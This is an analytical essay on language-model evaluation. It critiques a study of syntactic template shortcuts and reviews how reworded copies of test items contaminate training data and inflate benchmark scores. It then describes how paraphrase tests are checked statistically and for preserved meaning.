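A prompt containing only the name would be a useful control, because "Paris" alone may be enough to make a model write "France", but this control is missing. A helpful person might also answer "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?", assuming the last word was a mistake.

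### Teaching a model the shortcut

To test whether training can create this shortcut, Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open models, on 21,606 examples built from Wikipedia facts. Each fact linked two items through one of 17 relations, such as country, occupation or genre, and each relation had its own template. The template for country was "[place] is generally understood to have a fundamental association with [country]", and the model had to supply the country. The researchers kept the wording vague so that it would not reveal the subject.

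These are the results for the instruction-tuned models. Each cell gives the percentage correct with the relation's own template, then with another relation's template.

| Parameters | Exact | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 93 / 42 | 91 / 40 | 90 / 41 | 24 / 25 | 53 / 44 |
| 7 billion | 92 / 51 | 91 / 43 | 90 / 49 | 22 / 27 | 75 / 63 |
| 13 billion | 94 / 40 | 93 / 42 | 93 / 56 | 13 / 24 | 84 / 50 |

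The models scored 41 to 54 points lower on exact prompts when these used another relation's template, and the largest model lost the most. With the relation's own template, they scored almost as well with antonyms as with synonyms. The base models without instruction tuning gave similar results. Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models learned a spurious link between template and domain, which can override the meaning of the prompt.

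I would read the drop differently. The sentences never name the relation, so the template and its words were the only clue to which fact the model should supply. Even a model that had learned the training task perfectly would change its answer when the template changed. In one example, the 7-billion-parameter model correctly linked Catalonia with Spain when given the original template, but answered "province" when given the template that had stood for "instance of" (what kind of thing something is). The scoring counts this as an error, but "province" is a fair answer to the question that template represented in training.

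The antonym result is also weaker than it looks. In the antonym sentence for countries, a place "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" its country. Lacking a detachment is much the same as having a connection, so a model that understood the sentence might well give the same answer. Another of the paper's examples, "Common ignorance suggests that [subject] rarely connects to [object]", is a clearer reversal.

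If the tags alone determined the answers, disfluent prompts should have scored well with the relation's own template. They scored between 13% and 24%, slightly worse than with another relation's template. The synonym and antonym sentences for countries keep "is", "to" and "a" from the original, while the disfluent one keeps only "to". The models may have relied on these small words, or on the sentence making some sense, as well as on the order of the tags.

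The paraphrase results are better evidence that the models depend on the training format. The smallest model lost 40 points when the sentences were paraphrased, the middle one 17 and the largest 10, so larger models depended less on the format. But the largest model lost another 34 points when it was given a paraphrase of a sentence for a different relation. Paraphrases do not follow the training templates, so the model was probably using words such as "fundamental association" to identify the relation.

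OLMo-2 had already trained on trillions of tokens and must have seen many of the pairs, and the paper does not describe keeping the test pairs out of the fine-tuning data. Memorisation could therefore explain why the models still got 40% to 51% right on exact prompts with the wrong template. It can't explain the drop, because a model that had memorised the pairs would do well with any template.

A better experiment would name the relation in each sentence and train two models on the same facts, one with a single template for each relation and the other with every template used for every relation. If only the first model did worse when the templates were switched, the likely cause would be the one-to-one pairing of templates with relations.

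### Testing existing models

Shaib and colleagues also tested four existing models on tasks from FlanV2, a collection of instruction-training data. In Sentiment140, the model classifies tweets as positive, negative or neutral. E-SNLI is an inference task with the same three answers as MNLI. Of the four models, only OLMo-2-7B is known to have been trained on both datasets.

The researchers did not know exactly which templates each model had seen with which items, so they used the model's answers to sort the templates. A template counted as in-domain for an item if the model got the item right with the template's exact wording, and as cross-domain if the model got it wrong. They left out items that a model got right with every template. The table gives the percentage correct for in-domain and then cross-domain templates.

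| Model | Task | Synonym | Antonym | Disfluent | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | Sentiment140 | 85 / 48 | 46 / 33 | 15 / 14 | 59 / 24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | E-SNLI | 61 / 46 | 35 / 29 | 33 / 31 | 48 / 43 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Sentiment140 | 33 / 33 | 67 / 22 | 83 / 56 | 50 / 67 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | E-SNLI | 84 / 81 | 53 / 53 | 60 / 56 | 72 / 73 |
| GPT-4o mini | Sentiment140 | 100 / 44 | 50 / 44 | 25 / 44 | 88 / 67 |
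| GPT-4o mini | E-SNLI | 53 / 22 | 58 / 41 | 63 / 50 | 16 / 6 |
| GPT-4o | Sentiment140 | 69 / 36 | 50 / 14 | 50 / 50 | 75 / 57 |
| GPT-4o | E-SNLI | 44 / 21 | 89 / 72 | 89 / 74 | 33 / 21 |

Most scores are lower with cross-domain templates, and the drops on synonym prompts are often large. But the sorting method would produce drops even if no template were linked to a domain. Suppose replacing words with synonyms leaves the result unchanged four times in five. Synonym prompts would then score 80% with the templates the model got right and 20% with those it got wrong, a drop of 60 points.

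Models often succeed on an item with one phrasing and fail on it with another. In the master's thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models with several phrasings of each task. On average, 54% of the variability in results for individual examples came from the combination of a particular phrasing with a particular example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or worst for every example. Ordinary sensitivity to phrasing could account for much of the drop in the table.

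A model that relies on templates should have high in-domain scores on antonym and disfluent prompts. OLMo-2-7B also lacks this pattern. On Sentiment140, it scores 46% on antonym prompts and 15% on disfluent ones. On E-SNLI, where guessing would give about 33%, it scores 35% and 33%. These results look more like reliance on particular words, and they matter most because OLMo-2-7B is the only model with known training data.

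GPT-4o scores 89% in-domain on both antonym and disfluent E-SNLI prompts, but only 44% on synonym prompts. A template shortcut that works on disfluent, nonsensical prompts should probably also work on synonym prompts, so the synonym prompts or the scoring may be faulty. Any response containing the right label counted as correct, which may have let through responses that mentioned several labels.

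The broken prompts probably also contained more clues than "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" does. In the paper's antonym examples from Sentiment140, the tweet comes first, then a garbled or negated question, then the options "positive, negative, neutral". Many people would guess that they should classify the tweet.

Llama 4 Maverick's E-SNLI scores barely depended on the template. Shaib and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model memorised the items. However, the model did better on synonyms and paraphrases than on antonyms and nonsense, as we would expect if it was partly following the instructions.

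Some of these percentages seem to come from very few items. Llama's in-domain scores on Sentiment140 are all multiples of one sixth, and its cross-domain scores are all multiples of one ninth. GPT-4o's synonym scores on the same task fit 11 correct out of 16 and 5 out of 14. If those are the real counts, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven (Fisher's exact test).

### Later evidence

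No one seems to have directly replicated the five-prompt test yet. In the closest later study, *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, Farajidizaji and Raina (2026) told models to give the opposite of a text's true sentiment. Unlike "Where is Paris undefined?", this instruction has a definite right answer. They tested Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters on three sentiment datasets, using three wordings of the instruction.

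One test first finds the texts that a model classifies correctly under the normal instruction, then measures how often the model still gives the true sentiment when told to give the opposite. The smallest model made this error 94% to 98% of the time, and the largest 2% to 9%. Progress between these sizes was uneven. The 9-billion-parameter model failed 20% of the time on one dataset and 57% on another, and on the second its failure rate varied widely with the wording.

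This does not isolate the sentence pattern, because a model may default to the usual task however the instruction is phrased. But it does suggest that a small model's good antonym scores are weak evidence of how a larger model will perform. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* did not test reasoning models.

There is also evidence that models use too little structure. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested comprehension of sentences with nested clauses, like its title. As the sentences became more complex, models relied more on plausibility and less on grammar, with performance gaps of more than 25 points. The two findings are compatible, since a model could use a familiar pattern to guess the task and still fail to parse an unfamiliar one, but they don't show that structure generally overrides meaning.

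### How the shortcut inflates or deflates a score

The same knowledge can produce very different scores depending on how the test is worded. The 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model would get 93% on a test that reused the training templates, 53% on one that paraphrased them and 42% on one that switched them between relations. If the score is meant to represent requests in users' own words, the paraphrase figure is the best guide. Relative to that figure, reusing the templates inflates the score by 40 points and switching them deflates it by 11. For the 13-billion-parameter model, reusing them inflates the score by 10 points and switching them deflates it by 44. The deflation figures are less reliable, because another relation's template arguably calls for a different fact.

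This kind of inflation can easily happen by accident. An evaluator who formats a new benchmark with public instruction templates may be using the same ones the developer trained on.

Deflation is harder to demonstrate on ordinary tests. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *Syntactic Blind Spots*, collected maths problems that five small open models had got wrong. For each one, a program found the correctly answered problem with the most similar grammatical structure, and a language model rewrote the failed problem to match that structure. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, accuracy rose by 4 to 12 percentage points. Llama 8B's accuracy, for example, rose from 75% to 83%.

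The true effect of structure is probably smaller than measured. The researchers retested the models only on problems they had failed, so the score could rise but not fall, and the models might have solved some of these problems with any new wording. The rewriting could also simplify a problem. One rewrite removed an introduction about Luke spending time at the beach and began with the dimensions of the sandcastle.

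Williamson and colleagues also found that the GSM8K problems that models got wrong were more grammatically complex on average. But their complexity score includes a raw count of nouns, names, numbers and verbs, so a longer problem tends to get a higher score.

Training on more varied templates is a possible remedy. MIT's *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable* reports that the researchers who developed the five-prompt test have not tried this but would like to. Sadrieh found that fine-tuning on several phrasings of each instruction improved accuracy but did not reliably make results for individual examples more stable.

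### Running the test on a current model

The five-prompt test is still worth running, with some changes:

- Choose cross-domain templates by the subject area they come from, whether or not the model gets the item right with them.
- State clearly what the model should supply, so that switching the template does not change the right answer.
- Replace the antonym prompts with instructions that have a definite different answer, such as giving the opposite sentiment.
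- Include a prompt with only the name or text, to measure how often the model gives the expected answer without any instruction.
- Use at least 300 items for each score, which keeps the margin of error within about six points.

If the training data is private, an evaluator can't be sure which templates the model saw. But if the model scores much lower on careful paraphrases than on the exact prompts, the evaluator still has reason to distrust a score from a test with only one template.

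## Search the training data for reworded copies of test items

Word counts and sentence patterns help an evaluator judge how familiar a test's wording is, but they don't show whether the training data contains the test items. Developers usually search for exact copies and remove them, but reworded copies are much harder to find.

### How exact matching works, and what it misses

Most filters look for n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. With n = 8, a typical filter works like this:

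1. Split every test item into overlapping runs of eight words and put them in an index.
2. Look up every run of eight words from the training data in that index.
3. Remove documents that contain a match, or enough matches to cover much of an item.

Suppose one of the test items is:

> A baker fills 12 trays with 8 rolls each and sells 70 rolls before noon. How many rolls are left?

This item has 20 words and therefore 13 runs of eight. A web page that quotes the question contains all 13, so the filter removes it. Another page might have this version:

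> By midday, a bakery with a dozen trays of eight rolls had sold 70 of them. What number remained?

The answer to both is 26, but the two texts share no two consecutive words, so an n-gram filter would leave the second page in the training data.

Exact matching can also flag harmless text. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two different algebra questions with the same four answer options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on).

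Despite these weaknesses, matching text is still the usual method. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked at what nine model releases disclosed about removing test items from training data. Every method the developers named matches text. Only the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 also mentions a check based on meaning, and it gives no details.

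*K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes an 8-gram search of all the training data for items from 208 benchmarks. In the worst-affected part of the data, 0.026% of documents matched. According to the report, the search does not find paraphrased or translated items, so this low figure covers only exact and nearly exact copies.

### How to search by meaning

The alternative is to compare texts by meaning and then check the closest matches:

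1. Run every test item and training text through an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers (its embedding). Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. Calculate the cosine similarity between each test item u and training text v, which is u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖). It is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common.
3. For each test item, rank the training texts by similarity and keep the closest ones, perhaps the top 100.
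4. Have a person or a capable language model judge whether each of these is a copy.

The last step is necessary because no single similarity cutoff works for every subject. Yang and colleagues found that a cutoff of 0.8 might suit MMLU's abstract algebra questions but would miss reworded sociology questions. Lowering the cutoff to 0.4 would flag many unrelated algebra questions.

Judging every text without ranking them first would not work either. Spiesberger and colleagues trained a small model to recognise copies of programming exercises. It caught 89% of them and wrongly flagged 3 of 420 other texts. If 4 in every 10,000 training texts were copies, a classifier with those error rates would find three or four of them, along with about 71 false alarms. In practice there would probably be fewer false alarms, since most training texts look nothing like a programming exercise.

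### Early evidence from deliberately reworded tests

Yang and colleagues used a language model to reword the items of three benchmarks, then trained models on the reworded items. After 16 passes over reworded MMLU questions, Llama 2 13B, an open model from 2023, improved from 54.8% to 85.9%. On GSM8K, its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming tasks, a related model improved from 36.0% to 81.1%, while GPT-4 scored 67.0%.

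So a model can learn an answer from one wording and give it in response to another. But the models' exposure to reworded items was extreme. The researchers also tested them on the same items they had reworded, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would do on others.

Yang and colleagues also compared detection methods on 100 reworded pairs and 100 random pairs from each of three MMLU subjects. They used the F1 score, which penalises both missed copies and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect method. A 10-gram filter scored 0 in every subject, while a method that used embeddings and then a GPT-4 judge scored between 0.94 and 0.97. The filter scored 0 largely because the rewording procedure tried again whenever a detector such as an n-gram filter caught the result. This result shows that a rewording can evade the filter, but not how often ordinary rewordings do.

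They then searched real training sets. A sample of The Stack, a collection of public code, contained reworded versions of 31 HumanEval tasks (19%). CodeAlpaca, a set of exercises written by an OpenAI model, contained reworded versions of 21 (13%). One of those 21 tasks was to add up the numbers from 1 to n. An exercise that basic is likely to appear in training data even if it wasn't copied from the benchmark.

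### What a search of Olmo 3's training data found

Spiesberger and colleagues did a much larger search. They chose Olmo 3 because its training data is public, which is rare for a recent model. They embedded a 1% sample of the pre-training text and all the post-training data, then had Google's Gemini 3 Flash judge the closest matches. The study first appeared in February 2026, and these results come from the November revision.

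| Benchmark | Content | Test items with a match |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP | Short Python exercises | 100% |
| CodeForces | Problems from programming competitions | 76% |
| ZebraLogic | Logic puzzles solved by filling in a grid | At least 49.5%, as exact copies |
| MuSR | Long murder mysteries with two suspects | None |

The researchers say that standard filters miss reworded matches. The exact copies of ZebraLogic puzzles were missed for a different reason. In their report, *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers say they concentrated their n-gram filter on the last part of pre-training because earlier research suggested that models memorise most near the end of training. The ZebraLogic copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, which was used after pre-training.

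Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score was 18% after fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on preferences between answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. The researchers found no copies of test items in the preference data, so the rise to 28.4% had another cause. The copies probably explain at most the last 4.5 points, and some of that gain may come from ordinary improvement.

The figures for MBPP and CodeForces need more caution, because Spiesberger and colleagues counted "semantic duplicates", a much wider category than reworded copies. One of their instructions to the judge was to accept a training problem if it gave "significant algorithmic insight" into a major part of the test problem. They later sorted 2,350 matches by type:

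| Relation of the training text to the test item | CodeForces | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly word for word | 15.3% | 2.2% |
| Reworded in the same language | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| In another human or programming language | 1.9% | 8.9% |
| The complementary problem | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| A more general problem | 8.0% | 22.6% |
| A different problem statement with the same algorithm | 63.2% | 42.9% |

Only the matches in the first three rows are copies in the ordinary sense, and they make up 27% of the CodeForces matches and 30% of the MBPP matches. For CodeForces that is about 312 matches, which could cover at most two thirds of the 468 problems, and fewer if some problems have several copies.

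In one MBPP item, the task is to find the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a string. The search matched it with an exercise about finding the stretch of a list with the largest sum. The same algorithm solves both if you replace each 0 with 1 and each 1 with −1, but spotting that substitution is much of the difficulty, so a model that learned to do it would deserve some credit.

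Some of the matched training texts also contain wrong solutions. A C function for the volume of a sphere includes the expression 4/3, which C evaluates as 1 because both numbers are integers, so its answers are a quarter too small. The solution to a competition problem about two players eating cakes lets the second player maximise the number he is supposed to minimise. A model could learn the task from such texts, but copying their wrong solutions would not help it.

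The judge missed some real matches and accepted some false ones. Compared with the researchers' own labels, it missed 30% of the CodeForces matches in which the training problem was the more general one, which would make the 76% too low. On MBPP, it accepted 4.5% of unrelated pairs. At that rate, 100 unrelated candidates would produce four or five false matches per item, which alone might be enough to push coverage to 100%. But false matches can't explain why coverage was already 90% when the researchers counted only the closest match in each dataset.

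### Does training on copies raise scores on other items?

To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of half of a benchmark. They tested it on that half, on the unseen half and on a sister benchmark from a similar field. They predicted that the gain would extend to unseen items from the same benchmark but not to the sister benchmark, a pattern they call shallow generalisation.

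For MuSR, the researchers wrote new stories from the logical structure of each original mystery. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues or replaced the categories, such as colours with shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the tasks and had Claude Opus 4.5 write new solutions. As a further check, they trained on texts whose embeddings were close to those of the test items but that were not duplicates.

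| Benchmark (sister) | Training items | Seen | Unseen | Sister |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (True Detective) | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| | Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| | New stories, same logic | 85.8% | 86.2% | 29.3% |
| | Similar texts | – | 68.6% | 25.1% |
| ZebraLogic (ARC Challenge) | None | – | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| | Exact copies | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| | Paraphrased | 39.2% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
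| | Paraphrased, shuffled, new categories | 28.0% | 28.4% | 50.4% |
| | Similar texts | – | 22.9% | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| | Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| | Reworded | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| | Similar texts | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Only MuSR clearly fits the prediction. Its scores rose by about 20 points, while scores on True Detective, another set of mysteries, stayed about the same. The seen and unseen halves improved equally, so having a copy of a particular mystery made no difference. The model must have learned something general about MuSR mysteries, such as how their clues are hidden or how to set out an answer.

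Part of what Olmo 3 learned probably came from a stronger "teacher" model, whose step-by-step reasoning was included in the MuSR training examples. In one comparison using exact copies, Olmo 3 scored 87.1% with reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, which itself scored 91.6%, and 82.5% with reasoning from GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84.0%. Its score was therefore close to that of whichever teacher it imitated. Training on new mysteries with the same teacher's reasoning would show how much the copies themselves contributed, but the published comparisons do not include this.

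The flat scores on the related benchmarks are also weak evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues note that Olmo 3 performs close to chance on True Detective, which may be too hard for an improvement to show. ARC Challenge consists of science questions, so better puzzle-solving might not raise scores on it.

Training on paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely helped, and combining all three changes lowered the score by more than 8 points. The researchers suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too different from the test. Training on texts that were only similar lowered the score by 14 points, so this fine-tuning could do harm on its own. About half of the puzzles, including many counted as "unseen", had also been in Olmo 3's earlier training data.

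The MBPP results contradict the prediction. Training on reworded exercises raised the score on HumanEval, the most closely related of the three sister benchmarks, by 11.7 points, whereas training on exact copies did not raise it. The gain on unseen MBPP items was smaller, at 7.2 points, and could be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of 3.4 points. The HumanEval score probably rose because the reworded set contained several tested, commented solutions to each task by a much stronger programmer, which could improve a model's coding generally.

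### A more realistic dose

Real training data contains far fewer copies than these fine-tuning sets. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP item. They applied this rate to MuSR by putting four copies of each of 125 mysteries in a set of 10,000 examples. They then trained three base models on this set, a version with exact copies, and a clean version. These are the scores after ten passes over the data.

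| Model | Half | Before training | No copies | Reworded copies | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | Seen | 49.9% | 52.5% | 69.4% | 75.5% |
| | Unseen | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | Seen | 55.4% | 60.4% | 73.6% | 99.2% |
| | Unseen | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | Seen | 55.5% | 62.3% | 77.6% | 100.0% |
| | Unseen | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

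On unseen mysteries, the models trained with reworded copies scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained without copies. All three differences are statistically significant, but the test accounts only for chance differences between mysteries. There seems to have been one training run for each condition, and a single run's score can drift during training. Olmo 3's score without copies fell from 57.4% to 51.0% on unseen mysteries between the fifth and tenth passes, which accounts for about half of the final gap between its two runs.

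After five passes, training on reworded copies had raised Qwen3's score on unseen mysteries by 5 points (p = 0.017) but had not helped on the mysteries that were reworded. That is hard to explain as an effect of training, so the p-values probably understate the noise. Still, similar final gains in three models are unlikely to be luck.

The dose is less realistic than it sounds. It is based on the wide definition of a duplicate, and for copies in the ordinary sense the MBPP rate may be nearer 1 in 10,000. All 125 mysteries were also copied at once, so the copies made up 5% of the training set. Each mystery has two suspects, so guessing would score 50%, and the models started at or just above that. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how to handle MuSR mysteries at all, which 500 examples would teach whether or not they were copies.

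The results also show a weakness in the common check of comparing a model's scores on items known to be in the training data with its scores on the rest. Exact copies left a gap of 24 to 34 points between the two halves, but reworded copies left a gap of only 3 to 7 points because they raised scores on both. An evaluator who found such a small gap might wrongly conclude that contamination had not affected the score.

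### Is it wrong to train on common tasks?

Some researchers would say that none of this matters much, because a model that works well for its users is a success even if its generalisation is shallow. On this view, one way to make a model useful is to include every common task in its training data. If people often ask for a function that picks out the even numbers in a list, the training data should contain many such functions.

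Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this objection is valid and make two replies. First, they say developers should state openly that they are departing from the usual assumptions behind test scores. A test score fairly estimates performance on new items if the test items are independent of the training data, and copies break that independence. Second, they argue that filling in gaps between familiar examples, even perfectly, may not be a practical substitute for handling something new.

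Whether training on similar items makes a score misleading depends on what the score is used for. For a company whose staff need ordinary Python functions, a high MBPP score is accurate even if the training data is full of similar exercises, because the staff's requests will resemble those exercises too. But hardly anyone needs a model to solve artificial murder mysteries. People care about the MuSR score as a sign of general reasoning ability, and a 10-point gain from training on 500 MuSR-style stories is poor evidence of that.

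### Judging a developer's search

Most training data is private, so an outside evaluator usually has to rely on the developer's own search. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report by the chipmaker NVIDIA on two of its models, is a good example of what to look for. NVIDIA used both n-grams and embeddings to shortlist pairs of training samples and test questions, then had a language model judge each pair. The company removed 20,671 post-training samples that matched 6.0% of the questions in its 30 benchmarks.

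NVIDIA also tested the method on more than 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including paraphrases and translations, mixed with a similar number of unrelated texts from the same fields. The judge caught 87.5% of the altered questions from one benchmark and 79.1% from the other, and wrongly flagged only one unrelated text. Without such a test, readers have little reason to trust a developer's low contamination figure. NVIDIA's search covered only post-training data, so copies may remain in the pre-training text.

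The 6.0% is not comparable with the 76% and 100% for Olmo 3. NVIDIA used different benchmarks and removed a sample only if the judge rated the contamination severe, whereas Spiesberger and colleagues counted problems that shared an algorithm. Evaluators should therefore ask how contamination was defined as well as how much was found. *What Should We Remove?* (2026) has the judge label each pair "same", "subsumes", "variant" or "different", and flags only those labelled "same" or "subsumes".

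Variants are the hardest to classify. Yang and colleagues found a training question with the same structure as a GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother, but with different names and numbers. They left open whether this counts as contamination. A model can reuse the method from the training question but not the stored answer. Developers could report variants separately so that readers can decide whether they matter for the ability being tested.

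If a developer discloses nothing useful, a sister benchmark can provide some evidence. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend choosing one that covers the same field and on which the model scores well above chance. If a new version of the model improves greatly on the main benchmark but not on the sister one, the gain may well be shallow.

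## Rewrite the test items and check that the meaning survived

Most developers keep their training data private, but anyone who can run a model can reword the test. If the new items have the same content and the score falls, the original wording was probably helping the model. The main risk is that rewriting makes the items harder or changes their answers, which would also lower the score.

### How to run the test

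1. Decide whether to change the words, the sentence structure or both, and whether to reword the answer options as well as the question.
2. Generate the new versions, usually with a language model from a different family than the one under test.
3. Check that each new version has the same right answer and requires the same knowledge. Do this before looking at any scores.
4. Run the model on both versions with the same settings.
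5. Compare the results item by item.

Evaluators should also record how many items changed and by how much. A method that leaves half the items unchanged will show only about half the effect.

### Comparing the results item by item

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in both versions, with these results:

| | Right after rewriting | Wrong after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 720 | 80 |
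| Wrong before | 40 | 160 |

Its score falls from 80% to 76%. McNemar's test checks whether chance could explain the fall, using only the 120 questions whose result flipped. If rewriting had no systematic effect, flips in the two directions should be about equally common. With b flips from right to wrong and c flips from wrong to right, the test statistic is

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c),

which is 40²/120, or 13.3. Chance alone would produce a value that high about 3 times in 10,000. Comparing 80% with 76% as if they came from two separate sets of questions would give weaker evidence (p = 0.03), because it ignores the fact that most questions had the same result both times.

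Whether a difference is statistically significant depends heavily on the number of questions. With the same percentages on only 100 questions, there would be 8 flips one way and 4 the other, which could easily be chance (p = 0.39 with the exact version of the significance test). With a very large number of questions, even small effects are significant. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model from Anthropic, 83,870 questions with and without a prompt to reason step by step. It got 3,413 questions right only with the prompt and 1,454 right only without it. The test statistic is 788, which rules out chance, but the gain is only 2.3 points.

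McNemar's test can't show why the answers flipped, and a batch of rewrites that changed the questions' meaning would give a highly significant result. The test also assumes that the items are independent, so an evaluator shouldn't count five rewrites of one question as five questions.

### Do words matter more than structure?

*Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters on MMLU, SQuAD and AMEGA. SQuAD has questions about Wikipedia passages, and each answer is a phrase from the passage. AMEGA has open questions about medical cases, and a language model scores the answers against clinical guidelines.

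The researchers rewrote every benchmark in two ways. For the synonym version, they told Llama 3.3 70B to replace words with synonyms while preserving the meaning and any technical terms. For the structural version, they used a parser (a program that identifies the grammatical relations between words) to find main clauses that allowed one of eight changes, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one or "gave him the book" into "gave the book to him". The same Llama model then made the change.

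| Benchmark | Average loss with synonyms | Average loss with new structure |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (accuracy) | 7.72 points | 1.64 points |
| SQuAD (word overlap with the right answer) | 3.38 points | 2.72 points |
| AMEGA (score out of 50) | 1.25 points | 0.54 points |

Kostić and colleagues conclude that models rely more on surface word patterns than on grammatical structure. However, the synonym rewrites changed far more of the text than the structural ones. In the paper's MMLU example, the synonym version replaces five words in the question and rewords all four answer options, while the structural version makes two sentences passive and leaves the options unchanged. On SQuAD, the synonym rewrites had to preserve the answer phrase, and there the two drops in performance are much closer.

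Romanou and colleagues made a better-matched comparison. They had GPT-4o reword the questions of six multiple-choice benchmarks in three ways: by changing the words, by changing the sentence structure, or freely. These are the average losses in points for five of their eight models. Negative numbers are gains.

| Model | New words | New structure | Free rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.38 | −0.07 |
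| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 4.83 | 5.66 | 4.55 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.73 | −1.78 | −3.23 |

Seven of the eight models did worse with new structure than with new words, although the difference was always less than a point. The larger effect of synonyms in the other study therefore probably comes from how the researchers made the rewrites.

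GPT-5 is the exception to the small losses here, but its result is hard to interpret. It also lost about 4 points when the researchers added a persona or an emotional phrase to the prompt, so part of its loss from rewording may come from general sensitivity to prompt changes. The losses also varied widely between benchmarks, and the 95% interval for the worst of the three rewordings runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points. Claude Opus 4.5 lost almost nothing from rewording, although it lost 4.3 points from typos. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

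### Are larger models less robust?

On MMLU, Kostić and colleagues found that larger models lost more points when words were replaced with synonyms (a correlation of 0.84 between the logarithm of model size and the loss). On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models lost less (correlations of −0.47 and −0.67). The researchers conclude that greater size can sometimes make a model more fragile.

The MMLU result has a simpler explanation. Guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 39% can lose only 14 points before it reaches chance, while one that scores 85% can lose 60. Dividing the loss by above-chance accuracy gives a fairer comparison, as with the WordNet synonyms.

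| Model | Original MMLU score | Points lost with synonyms | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 | 18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 71.2% | 8.7 | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.5% | 9.5 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.0% | 7.0 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.4% | 9.3 | 17% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.0% | 9.7 | 24% |
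| Qwen3 30B | 77.2% | 8.4 | 16% |
| Qwen3 235B | 85.5% | 9.4 | 16% |

By this measure, the larger Llama and Qwen models are somewhat more robust than the smaller ones, and the Gemma models are all about the same. The correlation also includes two very weak models whose scores could not fall much. Llama 3.2 1B scored 25.7% on the original questions, and Gemma 3 270M scored 13.3%, probably because it often failed to give a valid answer.

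### Checking that the meaning survived

In the MMLU example in the paper by Kostić and colleagues, the question is which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more for survival than others. The right answer is "Hierarchy of needs". In the synonym version, this becomes "Ladder of necessities", and the wrong option "Expectancy-value" becomes "Anticipation-benefit". Both originals are names of psychological theories, and the instructions were to preserve such names. Kostić and colleagues don't report any human check of the rewrites.

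The rewrite changes the item from a test of whether the model knows what Maslow's theory is called to a test of whether it can decode an invented name that no textbook or exam would use. One could argue that the item is still fair, since the right answer is still option D and a model that understands the theory should recognise it under another name. But if the score is meant to cover wordings that people actually use, failing this item isn't a sign of an inflated score.

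Spoiled items might explain the steady losses in the table above. If the rewriting made one item in six unanswerable, every model would have to guess on those items and would lose about a sixth (17%) of its above-chance accuracy, whatever its size. The larger models lost about that much. The same pattern could appear if all the models relied on familiar words to a similar degree, so someone would have to read a sample of the rewrites to find out whether the items were spoiled.

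Human annotators can disagree about whether a rewrite is acceptable. In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge whether 4,452 rewrites of items from a social bias test followed the rewriting instructions, sounded natural and kept the meaning. On synonym rewrites, two annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.23 for ChatGPT's rewrites and 0.16 for DeepSeek's. On preposition changes, it was 0.76 and 0.92. Most disagreements were about whether a sentence sounded natural.

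The researchers also built automatic filters and compared them with the human judgements. People found a third of the synonym rewrites that passed the filter unacceptable, and more than half of the changes between active and passive. Some of these rewrites may only have been awkward, but awkward wording can also make an item harder.

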